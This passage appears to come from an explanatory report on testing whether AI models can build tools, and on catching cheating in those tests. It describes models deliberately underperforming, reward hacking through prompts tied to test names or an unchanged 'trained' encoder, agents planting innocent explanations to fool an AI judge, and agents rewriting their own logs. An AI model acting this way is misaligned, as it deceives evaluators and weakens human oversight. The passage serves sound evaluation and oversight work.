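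One check is to disguise the task. In the invented example, the testers could replace every word in the posts with a code number and ask the model to match "samples" to "sources." A program can still find patterns in the numbers, such as how often a source uses certain words together. Because the disguise removes useful information, a builder that tries its best on both versions should do somewhat worse on the disguised one. A builder that did much better on the disguised version was probably refusing or holding back on the original.

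Some models may see through the disguise, and a model could also deliberately underperform on every version. A low score is therefore always weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, because a model can choose to build a worse tool than it is capable of building, but not a better one.

### Checking the artifacts

A high score can still come from cheating, and how evaluators treat cheating attempts can greatly change the result. METR (2026) found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to the trade outlet R&D World, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

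A building test can avoid some of this difficulty by evaluating the tool separately from the run that built it. When an agent cheats, the testers can record it and start a new run. Testing the tool on hidden cases created after the build also rules out stored answers.

Other shortcuts are harder to classify. El Assadi and colleagues checked their agents' training data and found no run that had used a hidden question together with its answer. But logs and file comparisons revealed six submissions with prompts tied to the names of the test tasks, and one "trained" encoder that was identical to the original. Prompts supplied two-thirds of that submission's gain. El Assadi and colleagues point out that whether this is adaptation or reward hacking depends on what a benchmark is for. In a danger test, an artifact that works on new cases counts, however little training went into it. Testers who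 want to measure training skill can restore the original weights and see how much of the gain disappears.

Leaving these checks to another language model is risky. In Zhou and colleagues' security tests, some attacking agents planted innocent explanations in files the judge had to read, and the judge accepted them. Agents could also rewrite their own logs in the standard testing framework to hide what they had done. Testers should keep their own logs, and a person should read the code of any artifact whose score is surprisingly high. With ten builds per task, this is manageable unless the artifact is very large or most of its behavior comes from trained weights that nobody can read.
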